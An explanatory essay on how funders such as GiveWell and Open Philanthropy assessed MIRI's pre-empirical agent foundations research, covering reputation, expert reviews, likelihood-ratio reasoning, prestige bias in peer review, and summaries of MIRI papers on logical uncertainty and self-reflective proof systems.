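# How Funders Judge Progress in Alignment Theory That Cannot Yet Be Tested

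## What a funder of untestable alignment theory has to decide

Alignment theory is mathematical or conceptual work on how to make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend. It is part of the wider field of AI alignment. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes alignment as the technical problem of getting highly capable systems to produce all the outcomes their creators want and no others. Unlike a researcher who trains and tests AI models, a theorist writing in 2014 about machines more intelligent than people had no such machine to try the theory on. Such theory is pre-empirical, meaning that nobody can yet test its claims on a working system. Its funders have to judge whether it is making progress without the evidence that would normally settle the question.

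The best-documented case involves two organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years mainly explaining the dangers of advanced AI through public writing and a conference, the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 it took its present name and narrowed its activities to research (MIRI 2013). It then focused mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how idealised agents reason and make decisions, until 2017, when by its own later account it shifted to more engineering-heavy work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had since closed the agent foundations team.

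Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the case. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It is now called Coefficient Giving, and it says it has funded AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion in total (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2016 it reviewed MIRI's research before deciding on a grant, and it published its reasoning at length because it and others had found the work so hard to assess.

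### What agent foundations research studies

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out that most people, asked for the digit of pi at position 10^100, will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. The digit follows from the definition of pi, and people are unsure of it only because nobody has the computing power to work it out. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but take too much computation to work out. It differs from uncertainty about a coin that landed out of sight, since no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell.

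Standard probability theory forbids the sensible answer, which is to give a 7 a probability of 1/10. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from MIRI, gives the argument for a nearer digit, and the same argument applies to this one. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a consequence of arithmetic, as 1 + 1 = 2 is. One law of probability holds that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). So a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2, and therefore certain. If the digit is anything else, the same law requires the probability of a 7 to be zero.

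MIRI cared about this problem because an AI system would constantly face it. The system might have the full text of a program and still not know what the program will output, which is how MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced the problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that a machine reasons this way whenever it thinks through the consequences of a plan. Nobody can judge whether the machine is reasoning well without an account of what good reasoning of this sort consists of.

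Logical uncertainty is one of four topics that Soares and Fallenstein group under highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that seeks complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. The others are how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, what makes a decision good, and how to reason about machines smarter than oneself. Their agenda also covers two topics outside HRAD, tolerance of human error and the specification of human values. They argue for starting with theory by analogy with chess. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal play described a search through a branching tree of moves. No computer could build the whole tree, but the idea of it let programmers understand why a practical shortcut might work.

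No test on the systems of the 2010s could settle whether HRAD would do the same for AI, because the claim concerned machines smarter than people, and none existed. Soares and Fallenstein distinguish knowing exactly what problem a system should solve from knowing why a practical system will solve it, and they concede that the latter "must wait" for such systems to exist. Weaker systems would have been a poor substitute. If an image classifier of 2016 had worked well without any theory of logical uncertainty, MIRI could have answered that the theory was meant for far more capable machines, and if the theory had improved the classifier, a sceptic could have answered that this proved nothing about those machines. The methods were also too slow for anyone to try, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their own algorithm "ultimately impractical".

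It is also unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty, as Garrabrant and colleagues remark. Researchers instead list properties a good reasoner should have, such as assigning about 10% probability to a distant digit of pi being 7, and then check which of them a method satisfies. A method could have every property on the list and still be of no use to anyone building an AI system.

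### Relevance and technical progress

A funder therefore has to find out whether solving these problems would reduce the risk from advanced AI, and whether the researchers are solving them. Open Philanthropy asked these questions separately in 2016. Nick Beckstead, who led its investigation, planned to have the funder's regular technical advisers, who knew its aims, rate progress on MIRI's agenda regardless of what they thought of its merit, according to an email reprinted in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*.

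A good answer to one question doesn't imply a good answer to the other. The outside reviewer of a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on getting a theorem-proving program to reason about itself, thought few computer scientists could have done the work. But one of the advisers doubted that the problem would ever come up, expecting AI systems to reason by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. Conversely, it is easy to see why one would want an AI system that shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the pressing. But the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in comments that Soares reprints, says the first proposal for building one completely failed to work. Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress because it showed people there was an open problem. So a grantee and a reviewer looking for theorems can mean different things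 by "progress".

Relevance was the harder question, partly because the advocates of HRAD did not agree on how it would help. Rice and Manheim found four different arguments:

- Incidental utility: the research sheds some light on AI safety, whether or not it is the most important work to do. Against this, the decision theorist Wei Dai has argued that it might do net harm by speeding up AI in general.
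- Deconfusion: people are too confused about notions such as agency to build safe machines, much as nobody could have planned a Moon landing without calculus. Critics reply that experimental work on machine learning also clears up confusion, and that a loose theory sits too far from any real system to help.
- Precise specification: a theory of rationality could be exact enough to let engineers build at least one aligned system from the ground up. Some critics think good reasoning is too messy for any such theory to exist. Others think it could exist and be too costly to apply.
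- Prediction: the theory could be exact enough to forecast roughly how any AI system will behave, however its makers built it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for this, though some critics wrote as if MIRI did.

These arguments require different evidence. A few useful ideas would be enough to confirm the claim of incidental utility, but half of a precise specification might be worth very little. Soares and Fallenstein accepted the risk that work begun so early would turn out to be irrelevant.

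A programme is valuable only if its problems matter and its researchers are making progress on them, so the chance that it is valuable can't be higher than the chance of either. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder gives a 20% chance that the problems matter and a 50% chance that the researchers are making progress. If the two are independent, the chance that the programme is valuable is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Becoming certain of the progress would raise this to 20%, and further theorems would then change it only if they were also evidence about whether the problems matter.

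### Proxies and the likelihood ratio

When Coefficient Giving pays to reduce lead poisoning, it wants less lead in people's blood. That can take years to show up in population statistics, so it often uses the amount of lead in spices or paint as a proxy, an observable sign that stands in for what a funder wants to know. Researchers can later use blood tests to check whether the proxy was a good one. In Bangladesh, after the food authority acted on lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Alignment theory in the 2010s had no equivalent of the blood test. Academic standing didn't help funders much in judging MIRI either because, as Open Philanthropy noted, the institute was outside mainstream academia and few people had the right background to judge its work.

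That left five proxies, here in roughly the order in which a grantmaker meets them:

- The researchers' reputation and record should show that people who have been right or productive before are likely to be so again.
- Expert opinion should show merits and faults in the work that the funder lacks the training to see.
- A notable result should show that the problems are solvable and that this group can solve them.
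- Uptake, meaning use, extension or advocacy of the research by people outside the group, should show that others find it worth their own time.
- Success in recruiting should show that able people with other choices think the programme promising.

How far any of these should move a funder depends on how often the sign would have appeared anyway. The likelihood ratio captures this:

likelihood ratio = Pr(sign, if the research is valuable) ÷ Pr(sign, if it is not)

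Suppose a funder thinks a programme has a 10% chance of being valuable, then sees a sign that appears in 60% of valuable programmes and 30% of the rest. Among 1,000 such programmes, 60 of the 100 valuable ones would show the sign, as would 270 of the other 900. So 60 of the 330 programmes with the sign would be valuable, which raises the chance from 10% to about 18%. The funder can get the same result by multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2, the ratio of 60% to 30%, which gives 2 to 9. If the sign had not appeared, the chance would have dropped to about 6%.

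If a programme starts with a 10% chance of being valuable, a sign that most of the valuable programmes show, and that is twice as common among them as among worthless ones, still leaves the odds heavily against it. Raising the chance to 50% would take a sign nine times as common among valuable programmes. A sign that is equally common in both groups, a ratio of 1, gives the funder no reason to change the estimate, however striking it is. For example, nearly all researchers believe in their work, whether their programme is valuable or worthless. Open Philanthropy records that MIRI predicted the reviewers in 2016 would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, which in effect claimed a ratio near 1 for the review.

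Nobody has real frequencies to put into the formula, because there is no set of past alignment programmes of known worth. The ratios are judgements, and careful people will disagree about them. Using the formula makes a funder consider the denominator, the programmes that would have shown the same sign and been worth nothing.

### How a proxy fails

The signs that funders use to judge progress often measure something else. A hard theorem, for example, is equally good evidence of mathematical ability whether or not it has any bearing on AI.

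A sign may also depend on one that the funder has already counted. If an expert thinks well of a programme because of its founder's reputation, and a student joins it for the same reason, the funder should count the reputation, the expert's opinion and the student's choice as one piece of evidence. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the estimate in the example from 10% to about 31%, but if the second only repeats the first, the right figure is still 18%.

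Selection after the fact is harder to spot from outside. Suppose a group writes twenty papers, each with a 5% chance of impressing a reviewer by luck. There is about a 64% chance that at least one will, and the funder will hear about that one. Funders can fool themselves in a similar way by deciding what a result means after seeing it. Beckstead tried to guard against this by asking MIRI, before the reviews came in, to predict how they would go and say which outcomes should count as informative.

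Finally, a grantee can learn to produce the sign that a funder rewards. Yudkowsky, in the comments that Soares reprints, describes researchers who compete to look impressive and so drift towards problems that yield "proofs that look like costly signals of intelligence". He expected the techniques that would matter for safe AI to have very simple cores, of the sort that reviewers find obvious. If he was right, a funder that rewarded difficulty would get more difficult work and fewer of these simple ideas. Yudkowsky had an interest in making this argument, since it gives funders a reason not to mark MIRI down for papers that look easy. But any grantee that knows which signs its funder rewards has an incentive to produce them.

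## Judging by the researchers' reputation and record

Grantmakers usually hear about researchers before reading their work, and those who can't follow the mathematics may have little to go on except who the researchers are and what they have done. GiveWell was in this position in February 2011, when co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute (renamed MIRI in 2013).

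### GiveWell's search for impressive achievements, 2011–2012

Karnofsky already accepted much of the institute's case, including the claim that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's survival, but he doubted that the institute had the right team or approach. He wrote in his notes of the interview that he thought he knew too little about AI research to rely on his own intuitions, so he looked at how better-informed people behaved. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the ones he knew personally mostly disagreed with them.

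He also wanted to see "impressive" achievements, meaning things that many people had tried to do and few had managed. His examples were patents, publications and commercially viable inventions. The case for the institute depended on its staff having rare insight and ability, and he argued that such people should be able to produce something outsiders would recognise, even though he didn't think making AI safe required a patent. He expected visible successes to be much more common among groups with real insight than among groups without it, so he counted their absence against the institute.

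The institute replied by naming two supporters, the investor Peter Thiel, who had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 it had raised over the past year, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas and had found none. The staff also mentioned, as a smaller sign, that Google had hired a friend of the community. They planned to publish in academic journals and gain more prestigious affiliations. They were less keen on commercial products, because knowledge that helps people build any kind of AI might bring dangerous AI closer. Karnofsky thought speech recognition or translation software would be harmless enough, and said he would wait for the achievements even if there were good reasons for the delay. The worry about products weakens his test, since a capable group that shared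 it would have had no products either, but it doesn't explain the shortage of papers.

Karnofsky had said that a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind, and they spoke in May. In their jointly edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky asks whether the institute has produced papers or tools likely to help make AI safe. Tallinn answers that his knowledge of its research output is limited, and that its most important contribution by far is pointing out the problem. Speaking as someone who has programmed computers for most of his life, he vouches for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. He sees no need for the work to have commercial by-products, just as someone looking for a cure for a terminal disease would not need the cure to have another use.

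So the institute's best endorsement was mainly an endorsement of the problem, which Karnofsky already took seriously. Tallinn could vouch only for the researchers' character, not for the quality of their research. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and was later a technical adviser for Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, doubted that the institute's ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would apply to whatever happened.

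A year later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky gave the lack of impressive endorsements as one reason GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He had watched two of its supporters, Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, speak at the Singularity Summit, and had the impression that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might be supporting the conference, or ambitious technology in general, more than the theory.

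He was also unpersuaded by Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, which admirers treated as proof of Yudkowsky's unusual judgement. He pointed out that enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player would not show that the writer could play.

In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, the institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), conceded that the complaint about endorsements was generally true, but said that as far as he knew the institute hadn't tried very hard to get any. A lack of endorsements is evidence against a group's arguments if it has asked fifty experts and got none, but if it has hardly asked, the lack could just as well reflect how it raises funds. Muehlhauser was more impressed that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on the risks of AI and discussed Yudkowsky's work. He also disputed that worldly success was a good test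 of rationality, and described rationality as a weak predictor of success.

### Why Karnofsky stopped counting the missing endorsements

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had changed his mind, as he explained in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that up to 2011 he had regarded the lack of endorsements from people with relevant-seeming expertise as "the most important data point" about MIRI. He had assumed that any topic so important would have a community of recognised experts, and that if those experts did not support MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to write down.

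In 2012 he thought he had identified the counterargument. AI developers could build "tools", which display an answer and leave the user to act on it, as Google Maps does with a route. They would not need to build "agents", which act on the world themselves, so they would have less need for a theory of how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky then moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. He was more surprised by the reception of *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or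 pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Friends in the field told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that the strong unspoken counterarguments had never existed.

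He had come to think that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about those risks more than Bostrom and the relevant staff at MIRI.

How much experts' silence should count against an argument depends on how likely they are to have studied it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that experts who study an argument endorse it 60% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it is bad. If they have all studied it, silence is 40% likely if the argument is good and 90% likely if it is bad. That is a likelihood ratio of 0.44, which cuts a 10% chance that the argument is good to less than 5%. If there is only a 5% chance that they have studied it, silence is 97% likely if the argument is good and 99.5% likely if it is bad. The ratio is then 0.97, and the 10% chance barely changes. Karnofsky had been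 in the second situation but had treated experts' silence as if he were in the first.

The reversal concerned only the importance of alignment as a problem, and AI researchers' belated interest in that problem was no evidence that MIRI's mathematics would solve it. Karnofsky still used reputation, but in effect he now deferred to different people. He became more willing to weigh arguments that had caught the attention of the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He lost some of his faith in people with conventional achievements, who often seemed too busy to think carefully about such questions or had trained their habits of thought on different ones. His main reason for the change was that the effective altruism community had been early to see the danger of AI. He called this a major candidate for a "hit", but admitted that the question was far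 from settled.

### Reputation as a reason to give

In its 2016 decision on MIRI, Open Philanthropy counted the same early insight in MIRI's favor. It knew that MIRI had written about value alignment publicly and in depth as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. The technical advisers and the people deciding on the grant broadly agreed that MIRI should receive some support for this. But they had strong reservations about the research they had just reviewed, and the grant was $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year they had considered.

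A funder can reward past work as a prize does, without expecting anything further, but Open Philanthropy also treated MIRI's record as evidence of what it would do in future. MIRI had done good in ways that would have been hard to predict, such as helping other researchers and organisations get started, and Open Philanthropy thought there was a good chance it would do so again.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, went further in 2017 and used the researchers' record to judge the research. He had several doubts about HRAD, but MIRI's researchers were much more positive about it, and he considered them thoughtful, very dedicated, and good at thinking about existential risk from AI. Their optimism therefore raised the minimum credence he would give the work. He thought it would be a mistake to put as little as a 1% chance on their views being closer to the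 truth than his. He estimated a chance of about 10% that mature HRAD research would help much.

Dewey did not give a formula for this, but a simple one shows how much such a floor can do. Suppose a funder's own reasoning gives a line of research a 2% chance of being useful, while the researchers give it 80%. If the funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the researchers have it right, the combined estimate is:

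0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 9.8%

More than four-fifths of this figure comes from trust in the researchers. If the funder's trust falls from 10% to 1%, the estimate falls to under 3%. So the decision depends almost entirely on how much trust the researchers' judgement deserves, and very little on the funder's own analysis of the research.

Nearly all researchers believe in their work, so MIRI's staff could earn trust only with a record of better judgement than other enthusiasts. Dewey based his opinion on five years of conversations with them, reports from other people he trusted, and a large body of their online writing. The most straightforward specific example he could give was that MIRI had been among the first to make a strong case that AI was an existential risk.

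### Whether foresight about a problem predicts skill at solving it

Researchers who saw early that advanced AI might be dangerous had to be willing to follow an unfashionable argument and keep explaining it to people who weren't interested. To produce a theory that makes AI safe, they would need new mathematics, and the problem would have to be one that mathematics can solve. Karnofsky raised this point in 2011. When Tallinn said that tools for safety were clearly more valuable than awareness of the danger, Karnofsky replied that the question was whether this team could build them.

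Open Philanthropy's 2016 review praised MIRI's early account of the alignment problem but judged its progress on agent foundations to be relatively limited. As far as the funder could tell, the ability to describe the problem had not come with the ability to make progress on it. But one group is a very small sample, and the reviewers may have underrated the research.

Foresight is probably better evidence on the funder's other question, whether the problems matter. People who saw before almost anyone else that alignment would be important may also be good at guessing which parts of it will be important, and this is roughly how Dewey used their record. But the claim that a theory of logical uncertainty will help is narrower than the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, and could easily be false even if the broader claim is true.

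Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, had some historical evidence that good judgement carries over from one subject to another. He read about the Enlightenment and the history of science, and was surprised by how often thinkers who relied on fairly simple reasoning had turned out to be right. Jeremy Bentham, for instance, argued for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects, and found fewer than he expected. However, he kept no good records of this reading, and historians tend to be kinder to people whose ideas won. He thought this bias was somewhat less of a worry because so many scientists had succeeded in several fields.

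A fair record also has to include failed predictions. Karnofsky recalled that in MIRI's early years, its staff seemed to think they might well build a general AI themselves, with a substantial lead over every other group. They did not, and a funder who counts the 2001 warning but leaves this out is choosing the evidence after seeing the result. Funders do the same across groups when they remember the small ones whose warnings caught on and forget those that were just as confident but turned out to be wrong.

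### Whether the endorsers were independent and informed

Both supporters the institute named in 2011 were donors. Giving money is some evidence of sincerity, but it also gives the donor a reason to keep believing. Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, so his belief originated with the group he was vouching for.

Tallinn's search for a rebuttal was a real attempt at an independent check, because someone might have produced one. How much it showed depends on whom he asked. He said that, judging by his conversations with AI developers, they were not necessarily aware of the issues. People who have never considered an argument are unlikely to have a good answer to it, even if the argument is unsound, so his failure to find a rebuttal was weaker evidence than it seemed. Karnofsky had made a similar mistake in the opposite direction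 when he took AI researchers' silence as a sign that they had an answer.

By 2016 the people assessing MIRI knew the subject far better, but some of them had also been close to the work. In 2012 Muehlhauser condensed his argument for taking AI risk seriously from an outline he had developed with three others, including Nick Beckstead and Paul Christiano. Beckstead went on to lead Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, and Christiano was one of its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI mainly for papers by newer staff, partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older ones.

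Christiano also tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand better how the work could help because he had thought about the relevant topics for longest. Absorbing MIRI's assumptions over those years could also have made him optimistic, and the funder could not tell from his optimism alone which explanation was right. Not everyone in the circle favored MIRI, as Amodei's doubts in 2011 show. But in a field this small, the people who understood the research best had often learned about it from the researchers, while complete outsiders had trouble seeing what it was for. Funders could therefore find very few endorsers who were both informed and independent.

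### How an author's name changes a reader's judgement

Reputation can also affect what experts see in the work itself. The reception of *Superintelligence* may be an example. Its message was much like the one MIRI had been promoting with little success, and its author directed a research institute at Oxford, which Muehlhauser had said could bring credibility to the subject. But Karnofsky also thought the book was clearer than MIRI's writing, so we can't tell how much of the difference in reception was due to the author's position. An experiment can separate the effects of reputation and clarity by changing the author's name and keeping the text the same.

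Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects peer review, using a finance paper by two authors from the same American university. Vernon Smith had a Nobel prize and about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher, had 42. A journal editor sent 3,299 invitations to review the paper and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, because a name could not have affected their decision to take part. Each then received the same manuscript with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name on it.

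| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were about 3.2 times as high under Smith's name as under no name, and about 6.5 times as high as under Inoua's. Reviewers also rated the information as newer and the conclusions as better supported by the data when Smith's name was on the paper. Huber and colleagues suggest that a "halo effect" explains this, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the rater hasn't checked.

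This was a single paper with an extreme contrast between its authors, and the effect is usually smaller. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, studied all the submissions to a computer science conference. Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, and by 1.58 for papers from top universities.

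Some experiments have found much less bias. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists in six disciplines rated abstracts. The prestige of the author's university or country made little difference to the ratings. The experiment varied where authors worked, which may matter less to a reader than personal fame. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled studies are few and can reach incompatible conclusions. Neither the figure of 3.2 nor even 1.63 can safely be applied to reviewers of alignment theory.

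If a funder trusts a group for its record and then receives a favourable review from someone swayed by the same record, it has counted one reputation twice. Reviewers' attention to reputation can also hurt a group that lacks academic standing, as MIRI did. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that people new to a conference are underrepresented where reviewers can see authors' names. The conferences chose their own rules, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

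AI reviewers can also be biased by prestige. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, ten papers with randomly assigned author names and universities. In every field, the model rated the quality of papers lower when they were attributed to less prestigious universities. The effects on its recommendations to reject were smaller and less certain, and the model is now far out of date. Funders can still guard against possible bias by removing names and universities before the review.

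There is a case for letting reviewers see authors' names eventually. *The role of author identities in peer review* (Shah, 2023) reports that some theoretical computer scientists want to know who wrote a paper because an author's record gives them more confidence in "hard-to-verify mathematical proofs or wacky ideas". Alignment theory contains many such proofs and ideas. The conference that Shah studied hid the names until a reviewer had submitted a first report, then revealed them and allowed changes. Reviewers changed the overall score in 32 (7.1%) of the 451 reviews that other reviewers' opinions could not have influenced. These changes had no significant connection with the rank of the authors' institutions.

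A funder could copy this procedure at almost no cost. It would work best with reviewers from outside AI safety, because anyone in the field in 2016 who received an unsigned paper on logical uncertainty would have had a good idea of where it came from.

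## Commissioning expert reviews of the papers

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research, and not only its reputation, mainly by having specialists read individual papers in detail.

### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. According to Open Philanthropy, these were three finished papers, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", and an unpublished result on logical induction. All five belonged to HRAD. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflective reasoning, meaning how a system can reason reliably about computations similar or identical to its own.

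Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers. Each paper had two external reviewers, except the one on reflective reasoning, which had one because so few people had the right background. No external reviewers assessed the work on logical induction, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential at the time. Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it from a presentation.

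Beckstead explained the division of labour in the email that Soares reprints. The external reviewers would assess only what an outsider could be expected to judge: whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning "under deductive limitations". A reasoner has deductive limitations if it can't work out everything that follows from what it knows. Beckstead did not ask the external reviewers whether the work would reduce the risk from AI.

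Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the review form given to the advisers. The form labeled the section on significance "most important" and made comments on novelty and technical quality optional. Each adviser had to identify the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI hoped to overcome, then say whether the obstacle was real, how much the paper would help if it was, and whether another approach would do better. Advisers were also asked how the work was most likely to prove relevant or irrelevant, and how promising it was compared with other safety research.

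The reviewers knew whose work they were reading. The external reviewers' form linked to MIRI's own blog posts about the papers, and one reviewer mentioned looking at two or three others by MIRI. So the reviews may partly reflect what the reviewers already thought of MIRI.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, in particular how it might help make advanced AI safer, and had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

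Open Philanthropy published all five external reviews of the three finished papers without naming the reviewers. Three of the four advisers let it publish their internal reviews, so four of the six internal reviews of those papers are public. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied in writing to 24 passages from the published reviews.

### Proofs about a program's own replacement

The oldest of the three papers concerns programs that can replace themselves. Imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may install new versions of itself. Its designers could have it demand a proof that each new version is safe. To show that this precaution works, they need to get from "there is a proof that the new version is safe" to "the new version is safe". Logicians call this step a reflection principle:

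if φ is provable, then φ

No consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove, for every statement φ, that if the system proves φ, then φ is true. Suppose φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The principle then implies that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, which means that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system cannot prove its own consistency.

One way around this is to use a stronger system to justify the proofs of a weaker one. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) does this in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL), using an "inner" copy of HOL defined inside the "outer" one. Kumar and others had already shown that anything provable in the inner logic is true in every model of it, meaning every mathematical structure that satisfies its axioms. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds a model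 in which a sentence means the same thing as it does in outer HOL. If the sentence is provable in inner HOL, it is true in this model, and so it is true in outer HOL. They had to assume, in outer HOL only, that there is an infinite set of a vast size called a strongly inaccessible cardinal.

A system whose successors can also install successors needs the step more than once. With n + 1 such cardinals, one inside another, outer HOL can justify proofs that assume n of them, so each level uses up one cardinal. The paper's second result implements model polymorphism, an earlier MIRI idea that keeps the cardinals from running out. Each new version must come with a proof that covers every possible number of later updates. To show that a system stays safe for t + 1 updates, it is enough to show that whatever it installs stays safe for t. The number of cardinals needed therefore falls by one with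 each update, as does the number of updates left.

The external reviewer knew of no earlier system that could support an arbitrarily tall tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. Logicians had used these cardinals in a similar way before, so the reviewer considered the advance to be the link to self-updating software and the working code. The reviewer called the results "an important milestone", thought the writing was exceptionally good, and found the logical foundations standard for the field. The main complaint was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on any self-updating program. As far as the reviewer could tell, they had not even built a proof checker that would run inside HOL, which such a program would need. The approach might therefore fail at scale in ways nobody could yet predict.

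Soares agreed. Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but it was going slowly because HOL needed more development. Soares added that MIRI wanted to nudge people who write verification software towards tools that could handle systems that change themselves, and had no intention of building AI systems out of theorem provers.

Both advisers whose reviews are public accepted that the paper made progress on the problem MIRI had set itself, and one thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of. That adviser also suggested easier ways around Gödel's theorem, such as allowing only a fixed number of successors, or letting a system improve some of its components while they keep certain weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried the component approach and found it didn't help. Limiting the number of successors would work in a sense, but he thought it treated a symptom, and MIRI wanted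 to understand why its best models of reasoning could not handle self-reference.

### Probabilities that respect logic

MIRI presented the other two papers as a pair. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016), Soares wrote that MIRI could now solve each half of the problem of logical uncertainty separately but still had to solve both at once. One half is to respect logical relationships between statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The other is to learn from patterns, such as concluding from many digits of pi that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time.

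*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) addresses the first half of the problem. A way of assigning probabilities is coherent if it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and if the probabilities of mutually exclusive statements add up. No program can achieve this, because it would have to know the result of every computation, including every digit of pi. Earlier researchers had settled for programs whose probabilities approach coherence as the running time grows without limit. But a program can meet that standard and still give a statement an arbitrary probability until it finds a proof.

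Inductive coherence is a stricter standard for a program that assigns probabilities to statements in stages. Suppose fast programs could write out three lists of statements, and exactly one of the three statements at each position n is provably true. The probabilities assigned to those three statements at stage n must then approach a total of 1 as n grows. The probability of a contradiction must also approach zero, and a further condition ensures that probabilities converge.

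A short argument shows what this achieves. Suppose a fast program lists nothing but theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. For the other two lists, repeat a contradiction, written ⊥, at every position. Exactly one of the three statements at each position is true, so

Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(⊥) + Mₙ(⊥) → 1

Since Mₙ(⊥) → 0, it follows that Mₙ(φₙ) → 1. Eventually, the program must assign the nth theorem on the list a probability close to 1 by stage n, even if the theorem's shortest proof is far too long to find by then.

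Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It runs randomly chosen programs, treats their outputs as claims, and discards any it can show to be inconsistent with those already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that the algorithm ends up accepting it.

Neither external reviewer found a mistake. The first knew of nobody doing anything quite like this, but did not find the results particularly interesting and gave several reasons to doubt that they would help a reasoner with limited resources:

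- It wasn't clear why these properties were the right ones to ask for.
- The algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. It grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which passes four billion at n = 5.
- Someone who has to decide early has no assurance that the current probability is close to its final value, and the reviewer suspected that no algorithm could check this.
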